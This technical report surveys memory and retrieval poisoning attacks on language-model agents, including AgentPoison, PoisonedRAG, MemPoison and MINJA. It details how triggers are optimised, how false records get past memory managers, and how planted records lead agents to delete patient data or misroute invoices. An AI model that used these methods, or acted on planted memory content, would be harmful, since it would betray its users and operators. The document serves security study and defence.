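# Poisoning the persistent memory and retrieval stores of language-model agents

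## How agents store and recall information

Memory poisoning is an attack on the information that many language-model agents save between sessions. An agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or an email client, and acts on the results. A session is one conversation or task, and it begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can read while it works). An attacker who gets a false fact or hostile instruction into an agent's saved information can influence sessions that begin days or weeks later, without taking part in them. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since 2024 on research prototypes and commercial assistants. How the attacks work depends on what agents save and how the saved text gets back into the context window.

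### Why a context window is not enough

Context windows have a fixed size, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) estimated in *MemGPT* that the original GPT-4's window held about 140 short messages and GPT-4 Turbo's about 2,600. Windows have since grown a great deal. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) put Google's Gemini at 10 million tokens or more in *Mem0*, but still argued that longer windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any window. Relevant details can also end up far back in the conversation when people change the subject. A user might mention being vegetarian, spend hours on programming questions, then ask what to cook for dinner. Thousands of tokens of code now separate the question from the remark about diet, and models use such distant text less reliably.

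Agents also need external storage because each new session starts with an empty context window, however large that window is. Anthropic states this in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, and describes the files that carry knowledge from one session to the next. All the designs below save text outside the model and later put a small part of it back into the window.

### The main kinds of store

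The oldest design in use is a searchable database of documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, indexed them by meaning, and had a program fetch the five or ten passages closest to each question. The model then read the question and the passages together. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It was attractive because developers could update the answers by replacing the index, for example with one built from a newer Wikipedia, without changing the model.

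In classical RAG, the model only reads documents that someone else maintains. An agent with memory also keeps adding to it from its own experience, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. They concede that the distinction has blurred, since the two share most of their mechanisms. It still matters for security, because an agent that writes its own memory can store something an attacker told it.

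Some agents store records of past tasks, each with the task, the approach and the outcome, so that they can repeat what worked. A few also turn finished tasks into reusable procedures. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, consider corrupted procedures more dangerous than corrupted facts, because an agent follows a procedure step by step but only takes a fact into account.

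Mem0, built by Chhikara and colleagues, stores short facts about a user. A variant arranges them as a graph, with people and places as points and relations such as "lives in" as the lines between them. *A-MEM*, by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), describes a system that stores notes with keywords, tags and links to related notes. Adding a note can cause the system to rewrite the descriptions of related older notes, so one bad note may alter records that the attacker never touched.

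Other agents use plain text files. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads instruction files that its users wrote and notes that the model wrote for itself.

Finally, agents write summaries when the context window fills up. In MemGPT, the program warns the model at, for example, 70% of capacity so that the model can save what it needs. At 100%, the program removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and has a model write a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. The originals stay in a database that the agent can search, but by default only their summary remains in the window. Dash and colleagues call this process compaction and point out that the prompts for it usually do not ask the model to separate the user's words from text on a web page.

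### One write, step by step

Mem0 makes a good example because its authors describe each step. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has stopped eating meat.

1. The program takes the newest exchange, her message and the assistant's reply, and adds a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it.
2. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) reads all of this and extracts candidate facts, here that the user is a vegetarian.
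3. For each candidate the program fetches the ten most similar facts already in the store.
4. The model compares the candidate with those ten and chooses one of four operations: add it as a new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing.

A memory manager is a separate program or model that makes such decisions. The manager in *Uni-Mem* (2026) uses similar tools. Its update tool replaces a record's text and search data but keeps the record's identifier, so an auditor can't assume that the content is unchanged because the identifier is.

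Mem0's four choices depend on how the candidate memory relates to what the store already holds. They keep the store consistent but not necessarily accurate, because a false statement that contradicts a correct record can lead the model to delete the correct one. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, meaning where a saved item came from and who or what wrote it.

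### One recall, with numbers

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes recall in a way that fits most stores that agents search. The user sends a request, the agent passes it to a retrieval function, the function returns k entries, and the agent adds them to the request before the model reads it. The number k is small, and Xu and colleagues mostly used ten.

To choose the k entries, the program needs a measure of relevance. It runs each saved item through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. It does the same to the request. Then it compares the request's list q with each stored list m by cosine similarity:

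cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval ranks all items by this score and keeps the k highest.

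Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the contest. Say a user asks where to send an invoice, and the encoder gives that request the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5. The store holds three items, one of them planted by an attacker, and k is 2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stored item | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: invoices should also go to an outside address | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 | yes |
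| True: the accounts office handles the user's invoices | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | yes |
| True: the accounts office closes at noon on Fridays | (12, 5) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 | no |

The planted item displaces the office hours from the results. It ranks high because it is close to the question, and the formula does not take into account whether it is true or who wrote it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as maximizing the average cosine similarity between users' likely requests and the searchable part of the poisoned record.

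The attacker can also fail here. If the planted text had been embedded at (4, −3), its score would be 0, and the agent would never retrieve it for this request, even though it would still be in the store.

Retrieval ranks items as they were saved, after any rewriting. A-MEM computes a note's embedding from the original content together with the keywords, tags and description that a model added, so an attacker who tunes a text for retrieval does not fully control its final embedding. Some agents load memory without searching it. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads first) at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

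### Injection, poisoning and training data

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into persistent memory or a retrieval store, so that it affects later sessions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how memory poisoning differs from ordinary injection. An email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may record the statement as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. In an ordinary injection, the attacker has to get the text into the window each time it takes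 effect, whereas in memory poisoning one successful write is enough because the agent's own retrieval brings the text back.

Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, and the email in this example is both. In this report, a one-off injection is one whose effect ends with the session. Poisoning doesn't always need an instruction. Dash and colleagues tested payloads (the texts an attacker writes to cause the poisoning) that only state a plausible falsehood, such as a made-up network policy in an administration document. The agent saves the falsehood because it looks useful. A filter that searches incoming text for commands has little to find in such a document.

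Poisoning a model's training data changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, and so affects everyone who uses that model. Poisoning an agent's memory or retrieval store leaves the weights unchanged. The hostile text sits in a particular store and affects only the agents that read that store. Hu and colleagues note that stored text can be inspected and edited in a way that knowledge in the weights cannot, so an operator who finds a bad record can delete it, provided the agent has not already copied it elsewhere. They also describe systems that train an agent's memories into its weights, and for those systems this distinction would no longer hold.

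### Three stages, and why the rates multiply

A planted text has to pass three stages: insertion, where something derived from it enters the store; retrieval, where a later session recalls it; and use, where the agent acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists how each stage can fail: the memory manager may drop the payload or summarise it away, other records may outrank it, and the model may read it but rely on other evidence.

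For one attempt and one later session, then:

P(success) = P(inserted) × P(retrieved, given inserted) × P(used, given retrieved)

Each stage's success rate counts only the attempts that passed the stage before, so multiplying the rates doesn't require assuming that the stages are independent. An attack that passes three stages at rates of 80%, 50% and 50% succeeds in 20% of attempts.

The success rate for one stage of an attack can be misleading on its own. Dash and colleagues measured how often hostile content entered memory across all test cases, then how often the agent acted on it in a follow-up session, counting only cases where the write had succeeded. The second rate covers retrieval and use together. On OpenClaw, a payload set to take effect when the user gives some ordinary word of agreement entered memory in 67.89% of cases, and the agent acted on it in 13.79% of those. A payload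 that openly commands the agent to remember something entered memory in only 18.25% of cases, but the agent acted on it in 44.23% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives similar overall success for both attacks, roughly 9% and 8% of attempts. On Hermes, the overall rates are about 70% and 37%.

Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the agents to Hermes loading its memory automatically, which nearly guarantees retrieval. That is plausible, but Hermes also saves information more readily, and the follow-up rate combines retrieval with use, so the figures can't show how much each contributes. Both agents ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B.

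Published rates often cannot be multiplied together because their denominators differ. Yang and colleagues compute their retrieval rate over all sessions after the planted observation, including those in runs where nothing hostile was saved, so multiplying it by the insertion rate would count insertion failures twice. Their headline measure, here called later-task reach, is the share of all later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so it already covers all three stages. Zang and colleagues count a retrieval as successful even if the payload did not survive the rewriting. Their attack averaged 76.1% for insertion and 94.2% for retrieval. These rates multiply to 71.7%, but the full attack succeeded in 73.4% of attempts, which would be impossible if the retrieval rate were conditional on insertion.

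The stages also interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues ran four earlier attacks on four memory systems and found that rewording a payload to make it easier to retrieve cut its insertion rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Texts placed directly in the store were retrieved 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after a memory manager had processed them. The best insertion rate from one experiment and the best retrieval rate from another therefore don't show that any single attack achieves both.

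### What the attacker can reach

The number of stages an attacker has to get through depends on their access. The most powerful attacker can write to the store directly, so insertion is no obstacle. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this level of access. An insider might have it, or anyone who can edit a document collection that the agent searches.

A weaker attacker can only send queries, like an ordinary user, and has to get the agent to save something harmful from the conversation. MINJA and the attack in *MemPoison* (2026) both work this way. Zang and colleagues point out that such an attack can harm other users only if their agents read the same store, for example when a service pools its memory across users.

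The third attacker never talks to the agent, but places content where the agent will come across it, in a web page, a code repository, a product review or an email. In an example from Zang and colleagues, a documentation page falsely names a server as the official source for a software package. The agent saves this as an installation note and recommends the server weeks later. ChatGPT's false memories also came from content it read. The attacker in Dash and colleagues' experiments cannot see the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user. The attacker in Zang and colleagues' experiments knows roughly what later requests will be about, but not their wording.

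This last kind of access is the easiest to get but the least reliable, since the text has to get past a memory manager that the attacker cannot observe. Success rates for attackers with write access don't account for this step, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

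## AgentPoison and records recalled by a trigger

Researchers first studied attackers who can write directly to a store, and the stores they first attacked held documents rather than an agent's own records. AgentPoison combines techniques from two of these early attacks. Corpus poisoning tunes a text so that a retriever finds it, and PoisonedRAG adds a passage that changes the model's answer once retrieved.

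### Corpus poisoning and PoisonedRAG

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built passages that a search program returns for questions the attacker has never seen. Their attack starts from a random passage in the collection and swaps its tokens one at a time to raise its average similarity to a large set Q of sample questions:

maximise (1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over the questions q in Q

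E(q) and E(a) are the embeddings of a question and of the planted passage. The dot denotes their dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the vectors' lengths. Trying every word in every position would take far too long, so the researchers used HotFlip, an older method that uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each word swap would raise the score. To cover varied questions, they grouped the sample questions into clusters and made one passage for each.

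A retrieval model counted as misled on a question if at least one planted passage reached its top 20 results. A single passage of 50 tokens misled Contriever, a widely used retrieval model, on 84.2% of unseen test questions. Fifty passages tuned only on general search questions misled it on over 94% of questions from financial documents and online forums. Other retrieval models were harder to mislead. Fifty passages misled DPR, a model trained on matched questions and passages, on only 18.8% of questions, and it took 500 to get every model in the main comparison above 50%. The planted passages never misled keyword search (BM25).

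Passages tuned against one retrieval model almost never worked against another, even a closely related one, so the attacker has to know which model the victim uses. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the original method also assumes access to a complete training set of sample questions. The finished passages read like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out.

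Gibberish at the top of the results annoys a person who is searching, but it doesn't make a language model give a particular false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) addresses that second problem. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts with one part that gets the text retrieved and another that leads the model to give the false answer.

The attacker asks GPT-4 to write the persuasive part, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, then checks that a model reading only this passage gives that answer, and tries again if it doesn't. This took one to three requests on average. For the retrieval part, an attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval model puts the target question in front of the passage, so that the text closely resembles the question. An attacker who knows the model can tune this part with HotFlip.

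With five such texts per question in a store of 2,681,468, the system gave the false answer to 97% of 100 target questions. Tuning the texts against the known retrieval model also gave 97%. For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran corpus poisoning on the same store. The search program recalled nearly all the passages made by corpus poisoning, but the model gave the false answer to only 1% of the questions. Using the persuasive passage without the question in front gave a rate of 69%.

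The attacker planted five texts among millions, but the program passes only five texts to the model, and the planted ones took about 96% of those places. The model therefore rarely had a true text to compare them with. A successor, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one text per question.

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the target question in advance. That works for questions many people ask in similar words, but an attacker who wants to influence an agent can't list every request its user might make. AgentPoison avoids this problem by tying the planted records to a phrase that could appear in any request.

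### How AgentPoison chooses its trigger

AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) targets agents that store past requests with their solutions and reuse the pairs closest to a new request as worked examples. The attacker plants a few pairs in which the request contains a trigger and the solution leads to a harmful action. A later request with the trigger should bring up the planted pairs, and the agent should imitate them. Without the trigger, the agent should work as usual. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

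The researchers altered the stored solutions for two of their three test agents. For the third, a driving agent, they took genuine records in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger to the request. Someone checking the solutions would find nothing wrong, because each record is still a correct example of when to stop. The harm comes from the association between the trigger and stopping.

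Most of the method is a search for a good trigger x. Two losses, quantities that the search tries to make small, govern retrieval:

L_uni = −(average distance from E(q + x) to the centres of the ordinary requests)

L_cpt = average distance from E(q + x) to the mean of all such embeddings

Here q + x is a sample request q with the trigger inserted. The attacker finds the centres by clustering ordinary requests. Because of the minus sign, minimising the uniqueness loss L_uni moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones. Minimising the compactness loss L_cpt moves triggered requests closer to each other. The search minimises L_uni + λL_cpt, where λ sets the weight of compactness.

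A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the attacker needs both. Suppose the store holds two ordinary records at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which also serve as the two centres. The attacker tests each trigger on two sample requests, which gives two embeddings. The planted record's request has the first embedding, and a user's later request containing the trigger has the second. An ordinary request without the trigger is at (0.8, 0.6). The agent recalls one record, and λ is 1.

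| Trigger | Embeddings of the two triggered requests | Distance from ordinary centres | Distance from their own mean | Total loss | Planted record recalled with trigger? | Without trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | 0.76 | 0.14 | −0.62 | yes | yes |
| B | (−0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) | 1.40 | 0.99 | −0.41 | no | no |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.84 | 0.14 | −1.70 | yes | no |

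Trigger A keeps the triggered requests together but leaves them among the ordinary ones, so requests without the trigger also retrieve the planted record. Trigger B moves the triggered requests away from the ordinary ones but in different directions, so a later triggered request doesn't retrieve the planted record. Trigger C has the lowest loss. It moves the triggered requests away from the ordinary ones and keeps them together, so they retrieve the planted record and ordinary requests don't.

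Two more losses constrain the search. The target loss is the negative of the average probability that the model chooses the harmful action after reading a triggered request and the recalled records. An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate this average by counting how often the model chooses the action. (Chen and colleagues list the upper limit for this loss as 0.8, but the loss as they define it can't be above zero, so they presumably mean a probability of at least 0.8.) The coherence loss uses a small model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the words of the triggered request are, which discourages the kind of gibberish that corpus poisoning produces.

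Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so the program searches by replacing tokens:

1. A language model suggests several short phrases that suit the agent's task. These form the beam, the set of candidates the search keeps alive.
2. For each candidate, the program picks a token at random and uses gradients of the uniqueness and compactness losses to shortlist 500 replacements.
3. It samples 100 of them, favouring those that read naturally.
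4. It discards replacements that miss the target limit, unless they do at least as well on the target loss as the previous round.
5. It keeps the candidates that most improve the retrieval losses as the new beam, and repeats.

Using GPT-3.5, the researchers removed one loss at a time to measure its effect. Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval fell from 80.0% to 57.4% on the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% on a question-answering agent. Without the compactness loss, it fell to 63.0% and 38.6%. Removing the coherence loss more than doubled the driving requests' perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The evidence for the target loss is weaker, since removing it lowered the final success rate on the question-answering agent from 58.6% to 45.9% but raised it on a health-record agent from 58.3% to 83.6%.

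### Tests on three agents

Chen and colleagues tested each agent with two language models and two retrieval models. The rates below are averages over those four combinations.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in store | 23,000 | 10,000 | 700 |
| Planted records | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Planted share | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.29% |
| Test requests | 250 | 229 | 100 |
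| Retrieval | 81.2% | 63.8% | 98.4% |
| Target action, given retrieval | 80.3% | 43.1% | 54.7% |
| Final effect | 57.5% | 68.5% | 61.6% |

AgentPoison counts retrieval as successful only if every record the agent recalls is a planted one. It uses this strict standard because some agents pick the most useful of the recalled records before acting. The standard also matters for certified defences, which examine each recalled text separately and then combine the answers. If every text is planted, these defences have no sound answers to combine.

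The target action is a step in the agent's output: a decision to stop suddenly, a remark about the trigger in the question-answering agent's reasoning, or a plan to delete a patient's data. The final effect is the result of that step, and the researchers measured it over all test requests. For the driving agent, it is a planned path that strays too far from the correct one over the next three seconds. For question answering, it is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and for health records, it is a database command that deletes data.

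Averaged over all three agents, the success rates were 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the target action and 62.6% for the final effect, and accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by 0.74 percentage points. Comparison with corpus poisoning shows the value of a separate region for triggered requests. On the health-record agent with GPT-3.5 and one of the retrieval models, corpus poisoning reached 96.9% retrieval, close to AgentPoison's 98.9%, but it cut accuracy without the trigger from 73.0% to 67.9%, while AgentPoison left it at 72.9%.

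AgentPoison can work with only a few planted records. Average retrieval was 62.0% with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger. The paper's introduction combines these results into a claim about a single record with a single-token trigger, although they come from separate experiments.

Chen and colleagues also found that triggers tuned on one embedding model generally work on others, including an OpenAI model they could access only through its API. Triggers transferred better between models trained in similar ways. Corpus poisoning, by contrast, hardly transferred at all. Their explanation is that the trigger gives a request an unusual meaning, so any model trained on similar text will also place it away from ordinary requests.

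The AgentPoison paper tests two defences. A perplexity filter rejects requests that look unnatural, and a rephrasing defence has a language model reword each request before the agent uses it. With GPT-3.5, the final effect on the driving agent fell from 56.8% to 47.2% under the filter and 50.0% under rephrasing. On the question-answering agent it rose slightly, to 61.2% and 62.0%. The main text reports results for only these two agents and describes the attack as resilient. The appendix reports that rephrasing reduced retrieval on the health-record agent from 98.9% to 34.0% and the final effect from 58.3% to 17.0%. Rewording a request takes little compute, so this result is promising for defenders, at least against a trigger of two tokens.

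When the researchers tested robustness by inserting random letters into the trigger, retrieval on the question-answering agent was 84.9%, compared with 65.5% for the intact trigger. The method gives no reason to expect this increase. The settings may have differed between the experiments, in which case the defended and undefended rates aren't strictly comparable either.

### Problems with the headline figures

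According to its abstract, AgentPoison achieves an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Both figures need correcting. Only the retrieval rate averages above 80%, at 81.2% overall, and it averages 63.8% on the question-answering agent. The intended harm occurred in 62.6% of tests. Two poisoned records in a store of 700 are 0.29%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) labels the 81.2% and 62.6% correctly but repeats the claim about 0.1%.

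The health-record store was also much larger than the four records the agent normally starts with. Chen and colleagues enlarged it because almost every attack they compared succeeded against the four-record store. A new agent with few stored records may therefore be easier to poison than the agents in these tests.

The reported average accuracy loss of 0.74 points matches the table of results only if every gain in accuracy counts as zero. With the gains included, the average change is close to zero, which supports the claim that the attack has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy did drop by 4.0 points in one configuration of the question-answering agent, but with 100 to 250 test requests per agent, a change of a few points could easily be due to chance.

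The final effect is a bigger problem, because the three averages don't describe successive stages and can't be multiplied. On the health-record agent with Llama 3, one configuration had 100% retrieval, a target action in 21.5% of tests and a final effect in 65.6%. Retrieval never failed there, so the last two rates cover the same tests, and the agent must often have issued a deletion command without the reasoning step meant to lead to it.

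Some of the final effects were probably unrelated to the planted records. BadChain, an earlier attack whose trigger isn't tuned for retrieval, had the same final-effect rate of 65.6% in that configuration, with a retrieval rate of only 31.1%. On the question-answering agent with Llama 3, BadChain had a final-effect rate of 45.1% with a retrieval rate of 1.2%. The final effect there is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and the agent was wrong on 49.0% of requests without any attack. AgentPoison's rate in the same test was higher, at 72.5%, but much of that may be ordinary error. The results for GPT-3.5 on health records are more convincing. With the first retrieval model, AgentPoison caused a deletion command in 58.3% of tests, compared with 8.3% for BadChain.

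*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) has a better way to count successful attacks. The researchers run each task twice with the same random seeds, once with an empty memory and once with a poisoned one. They count a success only if the agent acts safely in the first run and does what the attacker wants in the second, which excludes cases where the agent acts unsafely even with an empty memory.

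AgentPoison still works on newer models. The error rates reported here, up to two thirds of health-record requests, came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which belong to an earlier generation, so they are little evidence of how current agents would perform. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) includes AgentPoison as a baseline on the same health-record agent with newer models. On the paper's first measure of attack success, for records from the MIMIC-III hospital database, AgentPoison scored 58.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 62.4% with GPT-5 and 45.3% with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Better models don't obviously help when the false record looks like the agent's own successful work.

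### Access to the store, and a user who types the trigger

The attacker in AgentPoison needs write access to the store and a copy of the embedding model, though the second requirement is much weaker because the attack transfers between embedding models. Chen and colleagues defend assuming write access by pointing to memory hosted by outside companies and to knowledge bases that nobody verifies, such as Wikipedia pages anyone can edit.

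The Wikipedia example fits only the question-answering agent, whose store consists of Wikipedia passages. The other two agents recall records of past driving decisions and past database work, and an attacker can't add to those by editing a public page. The attacker would need an insider, a breach or a careless hosting company, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do damage. The operator can also prevent such access with ordinary security measures. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that verifies a cryptographic signature on every stored record. Its designers include AgentPoison's planted records only as a sanity check because they consider them so easy to reject this way.

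The trigger is a separate obstacle, because a later request has to contain it. The optimised triggers are short and fairly readable, but a user is unlikely to type such strange phrases by accident. The attacker must either send the request personally, which requires access to the agent, or get the phrase into the victim's request. An attacker who can alter the victim's request could also try a one-off injection, but a filter looking for instructions would find only a few harmless words in a trigger.

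*MemVenom* (2026) attacks agents that browse the web and puts the trigger in what the agent observes on a page instead of in the user's request. The agent rarely recalls the planted memory when it views pages without the trigger. Other attacks don't require write access to the memory store. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker supplies documents that lead the agent to save false records of past successes.

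### MemPoison and selective memory

AgentPoison also assumes that a planted record stays exactly as the attacker wrote it. *MemPoison*, from May 2026, adapted AgentPoison so that its text entered through conversation, and found that a memory manager's rewriting badly weakens the attack. The manager may discard the trigger as noise, save the trigger and the false advice as separate facts so that the trigger later recalls only itself, or reword the trigger until it no longer matches.

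Their own attack, also called MemPoison, addresses each failure. GPT-4 writes a sentence, called a semantic bridge, in which the false advice depends on the trigger, so that the memory manager is more likely to save the two as one fact. The researchers also tune the trigger to look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarise. They score each candidate trigger with a name-recognition model and use its gradients to find replacement tokens to try.

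The choice among those replacements depends on two losses that closely follow AgentPoison's. One gathers triggered texts into a tight cluster. The other separates the cluster from ordinary texts, but only up to a fixed margin δ:

L_iso = average of max(0, δ − distance to an ordinary centre)

Once a triggered text is at least δ from a centre, moving it further away has no added benefit, whereas AgentPoison's uniqueness loss keeps improving as the distance grows.

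The tests covered a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Each started with 2,000 ordinary memories, and the attacker got a single conversational turn to add a poisoned memory. Each agent answered 100 triggered test questions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false advice, as a range across the three agents.

| How the agent stores text | AgentPoison, adapted | MemPoison |
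|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 43–72% | 92–99% |
| A-MEM | 6–31% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 91–95% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to AgentPoison, which was not designed to work through conversation. MINJA, which does work that way, reached at most 26% on the three selective systems. The ablation is better evidence for the new design. Without the semantic bridge, the attack on Mem0 never succeeded in the tests, even though about half of the attempts still stored both the trigger and the advice.

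A trigger of three tokens worked best in the personal agent. With four or five, the memory manager was more likely to paraphrase the name. Rewording had hurt AgentPoison on health records but had little effect on MemPoison. When a language model reworded both the memories and the requests, MemPoison still succeeded in 77% to 89% of tests, while the adapted AgentPoison failed in all of them. A strict perplexity filter cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but it also removed enough ordinary memories to lower normal accuracy to 71%.

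The poisoned memory also survived routine maintenance. After 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still succeeded in 92% of tests when the agent merged its memories, 95% when it updated them and 90% when it deleted less important ones. Forty rounds is a short period for an assistant that someone uses every day, so the results are better evidence of how the attack withstands these maintenance operations than of whether it would last through months of use.

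MemPoison's trigger still has to appear in a later request. The researchers suggest hiding it in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to read, or choosing a name that the victim is likely to mention. In a shared workplace assistant, the attacker can make the request directly. These scenarios are reasonable, but the main tests put the trigger straight into the request and don't measure how often it would get there in these ways. The attack may also work poorly on stores that combine embeddings with keyword search, a question the researchers leave to future work.

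They did test a working agent, Hermes, through its normal chat interface. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then asked medical questions containing the trigger in a new session. With GPT-4o, Hermes saved the recommendation in every attempt and followed it in 96% of tests. With GPT-5.4 the rates were 83% and 71%, and with Claude Opus 4.6 they were 20% and 12%.

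Claude Opus 4.6 had done much worse in an earlier experiment, following the false advice in 88% of tests. In that experiment, a separate memory system selected what to save, and Claude only answered questions from the recalled memories. The researchers conclude that safety training helps a model more when it selects what to save than when it reads something already in memory. The two experiments used different agents and probably different false advice, so their results aren't directly comparable. The difference is still consistent with how these attacks work, since a recalled memory reaches the model as something the agent has already accepted, with no sign of the conversation it came from.

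## MINJA and poisoning through ordinary queries

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, March 2025) introduced MINJA, short for memory injection attack, more than a year before MemPoison. MINJA is designed to poison a store that many users share. Unlike AgentPoison, it does not require write access to the store, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

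The agents MINJA targets, like the driving and health-record agents in the AgentPoison tests, reuse records of similar past requests as worked examples. Each record holds a request and the reasoning that followed. MINJA's attacker chooses a victim term that other users will type anyway, such as a patient's ID, which avoids AgentPoison's problem of getting an unusual trigger into someone else's request.

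The attacker still can't write the agent's reasoning directly, because a user writes only the request. An agent asked about patient A has no reason to look up patient B.

### From patient A to patient B

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The ideal record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. A model would struggle to imitate that example, since nothing in it connects the two patients. Dong and colleagues therefore begin the reasoning with a bridging step, a false statement that A's data is now stored under B. A model that copies the example starts with this statement, and looking up B then follows logically. The statement doesn't depend on the question's topic, so it works equally well for prescriptions, lab results and hospital visits.

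To make the agent write the bridging step itself, the attacker adds a note to the question, which the paper calls an indication prompt. The attacker then removes the note bit by bit, a method called progressive shortening:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds the full note, which claims that A's data has moved to B and concludes that the agent should consult B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, writes the bridging step and answers from B's data. The question, note and reasoning go into the store.
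3. The attacker repeats the question without the last part of the note. The agent recalls the record it has just saved, because the two requests are nearly identical, and fills in the missing part by imitation.
4. The attacker continues until only the ordinary question is left. If the agent still looks up B, the store now holds a normal question about A with diverted reasoning.

When another user later asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and repeats the diversion. The attacker removes the note because the agent searches its store by comparing requests, and a request with a long note attached is less similar to other users' requests.

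One of the paper's examples is a question about a patient's first recorded weight. The final record contains the question exactly as it appears in the dataset, but the reasoning contains the false claim that the patient now goes by another number, and the database code searches for that number. Someone who skimmed only the saved questions would miss this, though anyone who read the reasoning could see the claim.

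### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues attacked three research agents. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing database code, and they tested it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops in Webshop, a simulated online store. The third agent, which they built, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

Each test used nine pairs of a victim term and a target. For each pair, the researchers mixed 15 attack queries with 50 harmless ones, then immediately tried 30 requests containing the victim term. They also tried 30 requests without the term to measure the effect on normal use. For MMLU, they used 10 attack queries, 30 harmless ones, and 10 requests of each kind.

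| Agent and model | Data | What the attack swaps | Insertion rate | Attack success | Change in normal performance, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | Patient | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | Medication | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | Product | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | Product | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | Answer letter | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
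| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | Answer letter | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

The insertion rate is the share of attack queries that left both the ordinary question and the diverted reasoning in the store. Attack success is the share of all test requests that produced the diverted reasoning, whether or not the insertions had worked, so it already covers all three stages.

The paper's headline figures, 98.2% for insertion and 76.8% for attack success, are averages over the six rows. Secondary accounts usually give "over 95%" and "over 70%" instead. Both pairs of figures appear in the same version of the paper, the averages in the introduction and the rounder figures in the results section. In the results section, Dong and colleagues claim over 95% insertion for all agents and datasets, which matches the table's averages. They also claim over 70% attack success "on most datasets", but only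 two of the four datasets are above 70%. Elsewhere they correctly write "half of the cases".

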